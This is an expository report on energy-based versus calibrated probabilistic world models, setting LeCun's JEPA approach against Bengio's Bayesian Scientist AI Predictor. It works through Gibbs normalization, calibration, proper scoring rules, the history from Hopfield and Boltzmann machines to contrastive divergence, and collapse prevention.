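# Energy-Based and Calibrated Probabilistic World Models, and What Each Allows Us to Trust

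## Energies, probabilities and what calibration means

A world model is a learned model that predicts future or unseen states of the world, often given a proposed action. A robot could use one to predict what will happen to a cup if the robot's arm pushes it towards the edge of a table. Two prominent machine learning researchers disagree about what such a model should output. Yann LeCun, of New York University and the company AMI Labs, wants it to output an energy, a number that scores how well situations fit together, instead of probabilities. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) advised fellow AI scientists to abandon probabilistic models for energy-based ones. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the research organisation LawZero, wants explicit probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues,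 2026) proposes a system that approximates a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on the data by Bayes' rule. The choice matters most when somebody has to rely on the model's output, for instance to decide whether the robot may move its arm.

*From language models to world models*, an article from CNIL, the French data protection authority, notes that some people use the term "world model" for understanding the world and others for predicting its future. LeCun uses it for prediction and asks for a causal model. Given an observation of a system and an intervention on it, the model predicts an abstract summary of the outcome that leaves out most of the detail. Bengio and colleagues describe a system called the Scientist AI Predictor, which takes a statement that is either true or false, such as "the cup will break if the arm moves", and returns the probability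 that it is true. Both count as world models in this report, though they predict very different things.

### From energies to probabilities

An energy is a number that a model assigns to a configuration. The lower the number, the more compatible the configuration's parts are. In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) write energy as a function of what one has observed (x) and what one wants to know (y). Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, give snow and slow driving as an example of a pair that should have low energy. To make a prediction, one holds x fixed and searches for the y with the lowest energy. Training adjusts the energy function by minimizing a separate quantity, the loss, until combinations in the data have lower energies than other combinations.

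The usual way to turn energies into probabilities is the Gibbs distribution, which comes from statistical physics:

p(y|x) = exp(−βE(x,y)) / Z(x)

The normalizing constant Z(x), also called the partition function, is the sum of exp(−βE(x,y)) over every possible outcome y, or the integral if the outcomes are continuous. Dividing exp(−βE(x,y)) by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature β is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in energy affect the probabilities.

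Suppose the robot's model allows for three outcomes when the arm pushes the cup. The cup stays upright (energy 1), tips over (energy 2) or falls off the table (energy 4). With β = 1 the three exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018. They sum to Z ≈ 0.52, and dividing by that gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (the extra hundredth is rounding). Other values of β give other answers:

| Outcome | Energy | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
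|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays upright | 1 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Tips over | 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Falls | 4 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The order of the outcomes stays the same, but the chance of a fall drops from about one in eight to about one in 460. All the probability moves to the lowest-energy outcome as β grows without limit, and the three outcomes become equally likely as β shrinks to zero. Doubling every energy has the same effect as doubling β, so we can't tell how much more likely one outcome is than another from their energy difference unless we also know β.

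Adding a constant to every energy, by contrast, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising the energies by 10, to 11, 12 and 14, would multiply each exponential and Z by exp(−10), and the two factors would cancel.

Energies give the relative probabilities of two outcomes without computing Z, as the textbook chapter *Learning Energy-Based Models* points out. With β = 1, "stays upright" is exp(2 − 1) ≈ 2.7 times as likely as "tips over". But this ratio doesn't determine the probability of either outcome. Suppose the model had overlooked a fourth outcome, in which the cup comes to rest against a plate, with an energy of 0. The energy of a fall is still 4 and all the old ratios still hold, but Z rises to 1.52 and the probability of a fall drops from 0.035 to 0.012. An outcome's probability depends on everything else that could have happened, so Z has to sum over all possible outcomes. That can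 make it hard to compute. The sum is trivial with three outcomes, but nobody can run through every possible next second of video.

The term "energy-based model" covers both normalized and unnormalized models. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) defines such a model as exp(−E)/Z, which is already a probability distribution. LeCun and colleagues use the term more broadly and treat most probabilistic models as a special case in which the energies satisfy certain conditions and training uses a particular loss. So LeCun accepts that a model can be normalized but objects to requiring it.

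LeCun, like Bengio, accepts that energies should sometimes be turned into probabilities. The tutorial by LeCun and colleagues describes energies as "uncalibrated", meaning that their units are arbitrary. If two teams train models separately, an energy of 4 may be harmless in one model and alarming in the other. According to the tutorial, the only consistent way to combine the models' energies is to turn each set into a normalized probability distribution. LeCun's *Energy-Based Models*, the notes of a 2020 lecture, repeats the point, and both texts also mention the case where a system passes its output to a human who makes the decision.

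Probabilities can be normalized and still be wrong. The energies in the cup example were made up, yet the formula turned them into numbers that look like proper probabilities. LeCun and colleagues acknowledge that whether the results are good estimates depends on how the energy function was learned from data, not on the conversion. Forecasters call probabilities "calibrated" when they are good estimates, which is a more demanding requirement than normalization.

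### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she states. If she says "10%" on 200 occasions and the event follows on 20 of them, her 10% forecasts are calibrated. If it had followed on 60, she would have been badly overconfident that it would not happen. Calibration can't be judged from a single forecast. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes it as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, so checking it requires a record of both.

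The most common summary of such a record in machine learning is the expected calibration error. One sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of forecasts in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |frequency in bin b − average forecast in bin b|

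Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the forecaster above also gave 100 forecasts of 80%, and 65 of those events happened. The gaps are 0 and 0.15 and the weights are two thirds and one third, so the expected calibration error is 0.05.

This number can make a forecaster look better calibrated than they are. Suppose a bin covering 0 to 20% contains 100 forecasts of 2%, of which 12 came true, and 100 forecasts of 18%, of which 8 came true. The average forecast and the observed frequency are both 10%, so the bin contributes no error, even though the forecaster rated the riskier cases as safer. Bengio and colleagues want more than average calibration for a similar reason. Confident falsehoods are one failure that particularly concerns them, and a good average can hide a handful of these.

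Calibration is also harder to check when the forecast probabilities are small. Two hundred forecasts of 10% are enough for a rough check, since a calibrated forecaster would usually see between 12 and 28 events. Two hundred forecasts of 0.1% provide hardly any check, because the chance of seeing no events is about 82% if the forecasts are right and still about 13% if the true risk is ten times higher. Verifying a claim that some disaster is very unlikely therefore requires a far longer record or another kind of argument.

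Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be of little use. Suppose it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200. One forecaster says "30%" every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day. A second forecaster says "90%" on 50 of the days, when it rains 45 times, and "10%" on the other 150, when it rains 15 times. He is also calibrated, and his forecasts do help with that decision. His forecasts are sharper, meaning more concentrated, and sharpness can be measured from the forecasts alone, without weather data. Sharpness isn't enough by itself, since anyone can claim to be certain, so statisticians usually advise forecasters to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

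### Scoring rules and honest reports

One would like a single penalty that takes account of both properties and that nobody can game. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty can do no better than report what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report costs her something. (Some authors reverse the sign and speak of rewards, as do Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.)

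The two best-known scoring rules are strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event, let q be the reported probability and y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (q − y)². The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Suppose a forecaster believes a bent coin will land heads with probability 0.6. If she reports q, her expected Brier score is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which equals 0.24 + (q − 0.6)². The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at q = 0.6. If she reports 0.9, her expected score rises from 0.24 to 0.33. Her expected logarithmic score is 0.67 if she reports 0.6 and 0.98 if she reports 0.9. If she claims to be certain of heads, her expected Brier score is 0.40 and her expected logarithmic score is infinite, because she has reported a probability of zero for tails while believing it has probability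 0.4.

Even an ordinary-looking rule can fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, her expected penalty would be 0.6 − 0.2q. This falls as q rises, so she would do best to claim certainty while believing 60%. Training a predictor on that penalty would train it to exaggerate.

Proper rules also reward sharpness. The two rain forecasters are both calibrated, but the second is sharper and has a lower average Brier score (0.09 against 0.21). *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) states that, among calibrated forecasts, minimizing the loss amounts to maximizing sharpness. Proper rules differ in how heavily they penalize a given mistake. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but the second forecaster's logarithmic score is twice the first's (9.2 against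 4.6). This difference matters for rare and serious events, and propriety alone does not determine which rule to use.

The same mathematics applies to training a neural network, without assuming that the network has beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the expected value of a strictly proper score is lowest exactly when the model's distribution equals the distribution that produced the data, so minimizing the average score over a large sample should give a good estimate, under suitable conditions. With the logarithmic score, this is maximum likelihood estimation. The guarantee applies to the minimum, and a training run may stop well short of it.

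Both rules take a probability as input, and an energy alone is not a probability. Rearranging the Gibbs formula gives −ln p(y|x) = βE(x,y) + ln Z(x), so an energy supplies the first term of the logarithmic score but not the second. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) accordingly describes energy as a negative log-likelihood "up to an additive constant". This constant is the same for every outcome of one situation, so it doesn't affect which outcome is best. It generally differs between situations, however, so it must be included when averaging the score over many of them.

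Machine-learning papers also use "score" for the direction in which log-probability rises fastest. This quantity is not a penalty, so "log-density gradient" is a less confusing name for it.

### Chance and ignorance

A forecast of 50% can reflect randomness in the outcome or missing knowledge about it. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls that are either all red or all black, but we don't know which. The right forecast of "red" on the first draw is 50% for both urns. If we put each ball back after looking at it, the forecast for the first urn stays at 50% however many times we draw, while the forecast for the second becomes 0% or 100% after one draw.

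The uncertainty about the first urn is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the process itself. The uncertainty about the second is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. A Bayesian posterior separates the two by assigning a probability to each hypothesis about the urn's contents, along with a probability of red under each hypothesis. Neither the single number 50% nor a pair of equal energies for "red" and "black" separates them. Dawid and LeCun refer to both sources when they say that "the stochasticity of reality and limited perception" rule out predicting every detail of the world, and they list difficulty in understanding uncertainty as one drawback of giving up probabilities.

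The design of Bengio and colleagues adds a kind of doubt that fits neither name well. Computing an exact posterior usually takes too much computing power, so their Predictor only approximates one. More computing power would narrow the gap between the two, even without new data. New data could help correct the posterior itself, which can be wrong about the world because of a bad prior or too little evidence. Even a perfect approximation would reproduce that error.

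### What one may want from a predictor

Someone relying on a predictor will probably first want a bound on harm, such as an assurance that if a robot arm moves, the chance of injuring a bystander stays below a stated limit. Bengio and colleagues place a check called a Guardrail between the Predictor and the outside world. It compares the predicted risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it, and blocks the answer if the excess is too large. LeCun's design also has guardrails, in the form of extra costs that count while the system searches for a good sequence of actions. But limiting a cost is different from limiting a probability, since an energy of 4, for example, does not mean a 4% chance of harm.

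Bengio and colleagues define "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", meaning that the answer depends on the prior, the kind of model and the data, and not on the effects it would have once people act on it. An honest predictor can still be mistaken, but honesty requires more than calibration, because a forecaster who is calibrated on average could still slant the few answers in which he has an interest.

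Sometimes the Predictor should not answer, and its deployment layer can then return a symbol that means "no prediction", which can trigger a cautious fallback. It is hard to know when to do this, and normalized probabilities can hide evidence that none of the outcomes fits. Suppose the robot meets an object unlike anything in its training data, and the energies of the three outcomes are 11, 12 and 14. The probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, exactly as for the familiar cup, because normalizing discards the overall level of the energies. That level indicates a poor fit only if the system was trained to make it do so. For detection tasks, such as deciding whether an image contains a face, LeCun and colleagues say that one must train the system so that its energies rise as the image looks less like a face.

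## How the energy-based and probabilistic traditions developed

LeCun's energy-based approach and Bengio's probabilistic approach both go back to neural network research of the early 1980s. The main obstacle in that research was the normalizing constant Z, and the two traditions diverged over how to deal with it.

### Hopfield networks

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory that can recover a whole item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from one author's name and the year. Each unit in the network is either on (1) or off (0), and each pair of units has a weight. Storing a pattern adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same state in the pattern and subtracts 1 if they differ. Recall starts with the units set to match the fragment, then updates them one at a time in random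 order. A unit switches on if its weights to the units that are currently on add up to more than zero, and off if they add up to less.

Suppose four units store the pattern 1100. The weight between the first two units is +1, as is the weight between the last two, and the other four weights are −1. If we start from the fragment 1000, the second unit has an input of +1 and switches on, while the third and fourth have negative inputs and stay off, which completes the pattern.

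Hopfield defined the energy of a state as minus the sum of the weights between all pairs of units that are on. In the example, the energy falls from 0 to −1. He showed that with symmetric weights no update can raise the energy, so the network settles in a local minimum. Storing a pattern therefore means creating a minimum at that pattern.

These energies don't measure how likely anything is. The mirror image 0011 also has an energy of −1, although nobody stored it. In simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85% of random starts ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and about 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". Recall also gets worse quickly as more patterns are stored. A network of 100 units almost always recalled five patterns, but with 15 it recalled only about half of them with fewer than five errors.

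### Boltzmann machines

A network recalling a memory should settle in the nearest energy minimum, but one searching for the best solution to a problem should not stop there, since a much better minimum may lie elsewhere. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) added noise to the updates so that a network could escape poor minima when searching for, say, the most plausible interpretation of an image. Each unit switches on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ΔE/T)), where ΔE is the amount by which switching it on lowers the energy and T is a temperature.

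If such a network runs for long enough, the share of time it spends in each state follows the Gibbs distribution, with inverse temperature β = 1/T. The energies in Hopfield's network had no such link to probabilities. As Hinton (2007) points out in *Boltzmann Machines*, at a temperature of zero the noise disappears and the machine becomes a Hopfield network.

Because the machine defines a probability distribution, one can train it to match the distribution of some data. With T = 1, the log-probability of a state is −E − ln Z, and changing a weight affects both terms. The derivative of −E with respect to the weight between units i and j is s_i s_j, which is 1 if both units are on and 0 otherwise. The derivative of ln Z is the average of s_i s_j over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities under the model. Averaging over the training data gives the learning rule:

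Δw_ij = ε(⟨s_i s_j⟩_data − ⟨s_i s_j⟩_model)

Here ε is a small step size. The first average is how often both units are on when the network is set to training examples, and the second is how often both are on when it runs freely.

Suppose a machine has two units and one weight w, and both units are on in 70% of the training examples, while each of the other three combinations occurs in 10%. At w = 0 the model gives each of the four states a probability of 25%, so the rule raises w in proportion to 0.70 − 0.25. The two averages agree when exp(w)/(3 + exp(w)) = 0.7, which gives w = ln 7 ≈ 1.95. The model's probabilities for all four states then match the training frequencies exactly.

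Most Boltzmann machines have hidden units, which don't correspond to anything in the data. Hidden units let the machine represent regularities that pairwise weights between visible units can't, such as a rule that either none or exactly two of three visible units must be on. The learning rule stays the same, except that computing the first average now requires sampling the hidden units.

Learning takes so much computation because of the second average. It has four terms in the example, but about 10^77 for a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. Instead of adding these up, one lets the network run freely and samples its states. Hinton explains that a large network can take very long to reach its equilibrium distribution, especially if its low-energy states lie in many separate regions. Even then, he adds, the learning signal is noisy because it is the difference between two sampled averages.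 The network must be run and sampled again after every change to the weights. Ackley and colleagues called their algorithm "very slow".

### Restricted Boltzmann machines and contrastive divergence

A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of visible units and one layer of hidden units, with no connections inside a layer. Once the visible units are set, the hidden units are independent of each other, so one can sample them all at once. This makes the first average quick to compute, but the second still requires alternating between the layers many times.

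Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, cut this alternation down to a single round:

1. Set the visible units to a training example and sample all the hidden units.
2. Sample all the visible units given the hidden ones. The result is a "reconstruction" of the example.
3. Sample the hidden units again, given the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight in proportion to ⟨s_i s_j⟩_data − ⟨s_i s_j⟩_reconstruction.

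If the model already matched the data, a round of sampling would leave the distribution unchanged. A systematic difference between examples and reconstructions therefore shows in which direction the model is wrong, even before sampling reaches equilibrium. In slides for a 2006 tutorial, LeCun gave a lighthearted account in which Hinton got bored waiting for the sampling to finish, cut it short, realized that this was sensible and then came up with a complicated justification.

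Hinton's justification is that the rule approximately minimizes the contrastive divergence, which is the divergence of the data from the model's distribution minus the divergence of the reconstructions from it. The rule is approximate because he left out a term that is hard to compute. He checked whether this was safe on networks small enough to calculate everything exactly, and an update lowered the probability of the training data in only two of 1,000 random networks.

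The shortcut corrects energies only near the training examples, so a model could also give low energy to a distant region that the reconstructions never reach. Hinton thought this unlikely if the energy surface is smooth, and suggested longer sampling runs to find such regions. LeCun and colleagues point out that the method isn't guaranteed to raise every energy that is wrongly low. This would matter a great deal to anyone using the energies to detect unfamiliar inputs.

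Contrastive divergence also leaves Z unknown after training. Hinton trained a separate model for each of the ten digits. Each model's score for a new image was the image's log-probability plus that model's unknown ln Z, so he could not simply pick the digit with the best score. He fitted a further classifier on labelled images to turn the scores into probabilities for the ten digits, which required normalizing over only ten labels. The probability of the image itself remained unknown. The classifier got 1.1% of the test images wrong, against 5.1% for a simple nearest-neighbour method, though Hinton warned that his figure was biased because he had chosen the architecture on the same test images.

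### Bengio and LeCun's common ground

Bengio and LeCun worked on such problems together in the 1990s. They built a handwriting recognizer that combined a neural network with a probabilistic model of sequences and trained it by maximum likelihood. Later, with Léon Bottou and Patrick Haffner, they described a cheque reader that adds up unnormalized energies along each possible reading of the handwriting. Banks began using it in 1996, and LeCun estimates in his slides that it processed 10% of all cheques written in the United States. It read about 50% of cheques correctly, rejected 49% and got 1% wrong. LeCun and colleagues count it as an energy-based model, but the deployed version was trained by maximum likelihood. They say that a system trained this way assigns a well-defined probability distribution to the possible readings.

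The neural probabilistic language model that Bengio and three colleagues developed in 2003 also fits both descriptions. A neural network scores every word in the vocabulary by how well it continues the text, and the Gibbs formula turns the scores into probabilities. In his slides, LeCun cites Bengio's work from that year as an example of an energy-based architecture that can accept several answers. For "The cat ate the...", the words "mouse", "bird" and "homework" should all have low energy.

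Restricted Boltzmann machines then became the building blocks of deep networks. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh trained one machine on the data, then trained a second on the states of the first machine's hidden units, and so on. They also showed that a restricted Boltzmann machine is equivalent to an infinitely deep network whose connections run in one direction and share the same weights, so the same distribution can have an energy-based and a directed description.

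Bengio's group took up layer-by-layer training at once and presented a study of it at the NIPS conference in December 2006. At the same conference, LeCun gave his tutorial on energy-based models, subtitled "Structured Learning Beyond Likelihoods". In 2009, Bengio and Olivier Delalleau published a mathematical analysis of contrastive divergence.

### Normalizing in smaller pieces

Researchers who wanted to keep probabilities looked for models that don't need a sum over all possible observations. In *Connectionist learning of belief networks*, Neal (1992) trained networks with one-way connections, using a procedure similar to the Boltzmann machine's. Each unit has a probability of being on given the units before it, and the probability of a complete state is the product of these. The products add up to one across all complete states, so training doesn't need the second average, which takes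 a lot of computation.

Autoregressive models apply the same idea to sequences:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂|x₁) × … × p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible texts of 20 words. But if a model predicts each word from the words before it, computing the probability of one text takes only 20 normalizing sums of 10,000 terms each. Bengio's 2003 model does this using only the previous few words, and today's large language models use the same factorization.

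Hidden variables make directed models harder to handle because the probability of an image becomes a sum over all the settings of the hidden variables that could have produced it. Finding the posterior over these settings requires the same sum. Variational inference replaces the true posterior P with a simpler distribution Q. This gives a lower bound on the log-probability, and the bound is below the true value by exactly the divergence between Q and P (Hinton and Teh, 2001). The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, trains one neural network to produce Q and another to generate data from the hidden variables. It therefore usually gives only a lower bound on an observation's probability. Normalizing flows give exact values, but *Learning Energy-Based Models* notes that their networks must be invertible. Diffusion models instead learn the gradient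 of the log-density, in which Z does not appear.

Bengio's current proposal draws on Bayesian structure learning, which seeks a posterior over explanations of a whole dataset. For measurements of several variables, each explanation is a diagram G showing which variables influence which. Its probability given the data D is P(G|D) = P(D|G)P(G)/P(D), by Bayes' rule. Computing P(D) exactly means summing over every possible diagram without cycles, of which there are 25 for three variables and about 4 × 10^18 for ten.

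The Boltzmann machine has the same problem. If we define the energy of a diagram G as −ln[P(D|G)P(G)], the posterior is a Gibbs distribution with β = 1 and normalizing constant P(D). Statisticians have long dealt with this by sampling diagrams step by step, much like sampling the states of a Boltzmann machine. In 2022 Bengio's group began sampling diagrams with GFlowNets, neural networks trained to construct samples with probability proportional to a given score. The Bayesian line of research therefore still relies on unnormalized quantities.

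### Energies without likelihoods

LeCun's work on energy-based models at New York University began in September 2003, according to his project page. In *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models*, LeCun and Huang credit the name to Yee Whye Teh and colleagues, who used it for probabilistic models and considered only training by likelihood. LeCun and Huang widened the term to include other losses and models that cannot be normalized. For example, if the energy levels off far from the right answer, the integral of exp(−E) may be infinite, so the model cannot be turned into a probability distribution.

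The new losses changed how training raises the energies of wrong answers. Maximum likelihood raises the energy of every answer in proportion to its probability, so it needs the second average. A margin loss raises only the energy of the lowest-energy wrong answer, and stops once that energy exceeds the right answer's by a set amount. This is enough for finding the best answer, but the resulting energy differences need not correspond to probability ratios.

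LeCun's group applied a similar loss to faces in 2005. Two identical copies of a network each encode one photograph, and the energy is the distance between the encodings. Training lowers the energy for photographs of the same person and raises it for photographs of different people. If training only lowered the energy, the network could give every photograph the same encoding, a failure known as collapse. The system decides whether two photographs match by comparing the energy with a threshold, without computing probabilities. These decisions were usable, but their error rates depended on the photographs. LeCun reports that, at a threshold that wrongly accepted 10% of non-matching pairs, the system rejected no genuine pairs in one dataset and 11% in a harder one.

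Comparing encodings in this way is called joint embedding. In a 2022 position paper, LeCun added a prediction step and called the result a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA predicts the encoding of something unseen, such as the next part of a video, from the encoding of what came before, and the prediction error serves as the energy. He and colleagues at Meta published a version for images in 2023 and one for video in 2024.

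## LeCun's case for energies without normalization

LeCun raised most of his objections to probabilistic models almost twenty years before the JEPA. In their 2004 slides, *Loss Functions for Energy-Based Models With Applications to Object Recognition*, LeCun and Huang credited probabilistic models with a well-justified loss function and with parts that combine neatly, but called normalization "an unnecessary aggravation". LeCun's later talks add arguments from his attempts to predict video.

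### The objections to normalizing

LeCun's most practical objection is that nobody can compute Z for video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he points out that a language model can easily give a probability to every possible next word, because there are finitely many words. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible video frame. Even a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about 10^29,592 possible versions.

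Researchers have tried to handle video as language models handle text, by cutting frames into small squares and treating each square as a word, but LeCun says that this "doesn't work that well". Dawid and LeCun add that normalizing step by step can cause errors known as label bias. Suppose a handwriting recognition program must choose between "cat" and "dog". The first letter is smudged and looks slightly more like a "c" (60%) than a "d" (40%), while the other two letters are clearly "og". After a "c", the only possible letters are "a" and then "t", so each gets a probability of 100% however little the ink looks like it. "Cat" therefore gets a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%. If the program adds up energies over the whole word instead, the poor fit of "a" and "t" counts against "cat". Normalizing once over both words would also solve the problem, so label bias is not a reason to avoid probabilities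 altogether.

Z can also be infinite. LeCun and Huang's example is a model that has learned y = x². If its energy is (y − x²)², then Z is about 1.77 for every x and the model is a Gaussian. But the energy could instead level off away from the curve, for instance at 1, so that a very wrong answer gets no higher energy than a moderately wrong one. The model would give the same answers, because the lowest energy is still at y = x², but exp(−E) would never drop below about 0.37, so its integral over all y would be infinite. We could make Z finite by restricting y to a range, but the probabilities would then depend on the range we chose. The chance that y is within 1 of the right answer would be about 4% for a range of width 100 and 0.4% for a range of width 1,000.

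LeCun and Huang also complain that practitioners break normalization anyway. In image recognition, for example, people multiply a probability for an object's appearance by one for its shape, and raise the first to some power because this works better. The result no longer adds up to one, and they have to invent a justification. In terms of energies, the power is just a weight on one of two terms and needs no probabilistic justification.

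The objection that matters most for Bengio's proposal is that decisions don't require probabilities. LeCun and Huang argue that if a system only has to pick the best answer, that answer only needs to rank first, and maximizing the likelihood solves a harder problem than necessary. Dawid and LeCun give the examples of driving and chess, where a program can choose its moves by scoring positions.

This is true of many decisions, but not of those where some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose the robot from the earlier example can either push the cup now or first move it away from the edge. Moving it takes effort, which we count as a loss of 1, and we count a fall as a loss of 20. With the same energies as before, the probability of a fall is 0.12 if β = 0.5 and 0.04 if β = 1, so the expected loss from pushing now is about 2.4 or 0.7. The robot should therefore move the cup first if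 β = 0.5 and push it now if β = 1, although the energies are identical. One could train a system to rank the two actions directly, but it might need retraining whenever the loss from a fall changed.

Maximum likelihood can also drive energies to extremes, as LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, argues. The problem arises when the data lie on a thin surface within a much larger space, as real photographs do among all possible images. Take y = x² again, with training points exactly on the curve, and suppose the model is a Gaussian of adjustable width σ around it. Narrowing the Gaussian always raises the likelihood:

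| Width σ | Log-density at the data | Energy at a distance of 0.1 from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 6.0 | 5,000 |

There is no best width, and the energy surface becomes an ever deeper and narrower canyon. LeCun wants smooth energies because his systems look for good answers by following the slope of the energy. He accepts that penalizing steep slopes would solve the problem and is equivalent to using a prior, but asks why one would then use a probabilistic model at all. A Bayesian could reply that the prior was part of the model from the start. Noise in the data also limits how narrow the canyon becomes. If the points scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the likelihood is highest at about σ = 0.05.

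Finally, LeCun objects that generative models, which predict the observation itself, have to predict its every detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who may need to anticipate what other cars will do but not the position of each leaf on roadside trees. Under a squared-error penalty, a model that makes a single prediction for each pixel does best by averaging the plausible futures. If a ball may roll left or right, the model predicts two half-faded balls. In *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, a press interview, LeCun calls his earlier attempts to predict video frames with generative networks "a complete failure". An extra input that selects one future could let the model draw it sharply, but the model would still have to draw the leaves. Scientists leave such detail out. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure of a gas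 to its temperature without tracking individual molecules.

### Which probabilities the objections apply to

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the cup will break, Z is a sum of two terms, so it is finite and easy to compute. The likelihood also can't grow without limit the way it does in the canyon example, because no probability can exceed one. These three objections are therefore about densities over images, video and other continuous data. They may also apply to densities over a JEPA's encodings, which are continuous and can have many dimensions. In the same press interview, LeCun says it's "too much to ask for a world model to be completely probabilistic", which leaves room for a model that is probabilistic about some things.

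The argument from decisions works only for users who just need a ranking. Someone who wants to keep the risk of injury below a stated limit needs to know the probability of injury. If the argument worked for every decision, Bengio's Predictor would be unnecessary, because the argument applies to all probabilities, including answers to yes-or-no questions.

The argument about detail supports abstraction, but one can accept it and still want probabilities, because a model can give a normalized distribution over a few abstract outcomes. Bengio's yes-or-no statements also omit details such as the leaves.

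### Predicting encodings

LeCun's alternative is the JEPA, which encodes both the observation x and the target y. Its predictor takes the encoding of x, a proposed action a and a latent variable z, which stands for whatever x and a leave open. The prediction error, measured as a distance D, is the energy:

E(x, y, a, z) = D(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), a, z))

The encoders can discard details that are hard to predict, such as the leaves, but they may also discard something that matters. To compute the energy of a possible future y, one tries different values of z and keeps the lowest energy.

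Suppose a car ahead will turn left or right, and the encoder represents these futures as −1 and +1. Without z, the predictor can output only one number. If both turns are equally common, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0. Both turns then have an energy of 1, while a future halfway between them, which never happens, has an energy of 0. If z can take two values, the predictor can output −1 for one and +1 for the other. Both turns then have an energy of 0, and the halfway future has an energy of 1.

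These energies would be the same if the car turned right 90% of the time, because taking the minimum over z shows which futures are possible but not how often each occurs. Dawid and LeCun describe an alternative that sums exp(−βE) over all values of z, but they note that this takes a lot of computation in high dimensions and that people usually take the minimum instead.

The latent variable z must not carry too much information. If z could be any number, the predictor could ignore x and output z. Every future would then match some value of z and have an energy of 0.

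### Collapse and how to prevent it

That failure is one form of collapse, in which the energy is low everywhere. Collapse can also come from the encoders, as when a face-matching network gives every photograph the same encoding. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, where the encodings vary along only a few of the available dimensions.

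LeCun and Huang demonstrated collapse in 2004 on the y = x² problem. Lowering the energy of the training points worked when the energy was a fixed quadratic function of y, because lowering it in one place raised it elsewhere. The same training made another architecture collapse. A margin loss was one way to prevent this. They also trained that architecture by maximum likelihood, which took few iterations but a lot of computation for each.

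The margin loss is an example of contrastive training, which lowers the energy of a training pair (x, y) and raises that of a wrong answer ŷ:

L = max(0, E(x, y) − E(x, ŷ) + m)

Here m is the margin. LeCun classes maximum likelihood as contrastive too, since it raises the energy of every answer. He objects to all these methods because they need too many wrong answers in high dimensions. Two points can enclose a point on a line, but enclosing it with the corners of a cube in d dimensions takes 2^d points, or about 10^60 for d = 200. Real systems use far fewer and rely on the network to generalize. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), he says that contrastive joint embedding only works for image encodings of around 200 dimensions.

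LeCun prefers regularized training, which limits how much of the space can have low energy without using wrong answers. For a JEPA, this means minimizing the prediction error while keeping the encodings of x and y as informative as possible and z as uninformative as possible. If the encodings of different inputs are spread out, a prediction can't be close to all of them, so most possible futures must have high energy.

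VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, measures this spread over a batch of inputs. Its loss has three weighted terms:

L = λ × (prediction error) + μV + νC

V = (1/d) Σ_j max(0, 1 − √Var(s_j))

C = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} Cov(s_i, s_j)²

Here s_j is the j-th of an encoding's d components, and the system computes V and C for both encoders. V penalizes any component whose standard deviation is below 1, which prevents complete collapse. C penalizes components that vary together, which discourages dimensional collapse.

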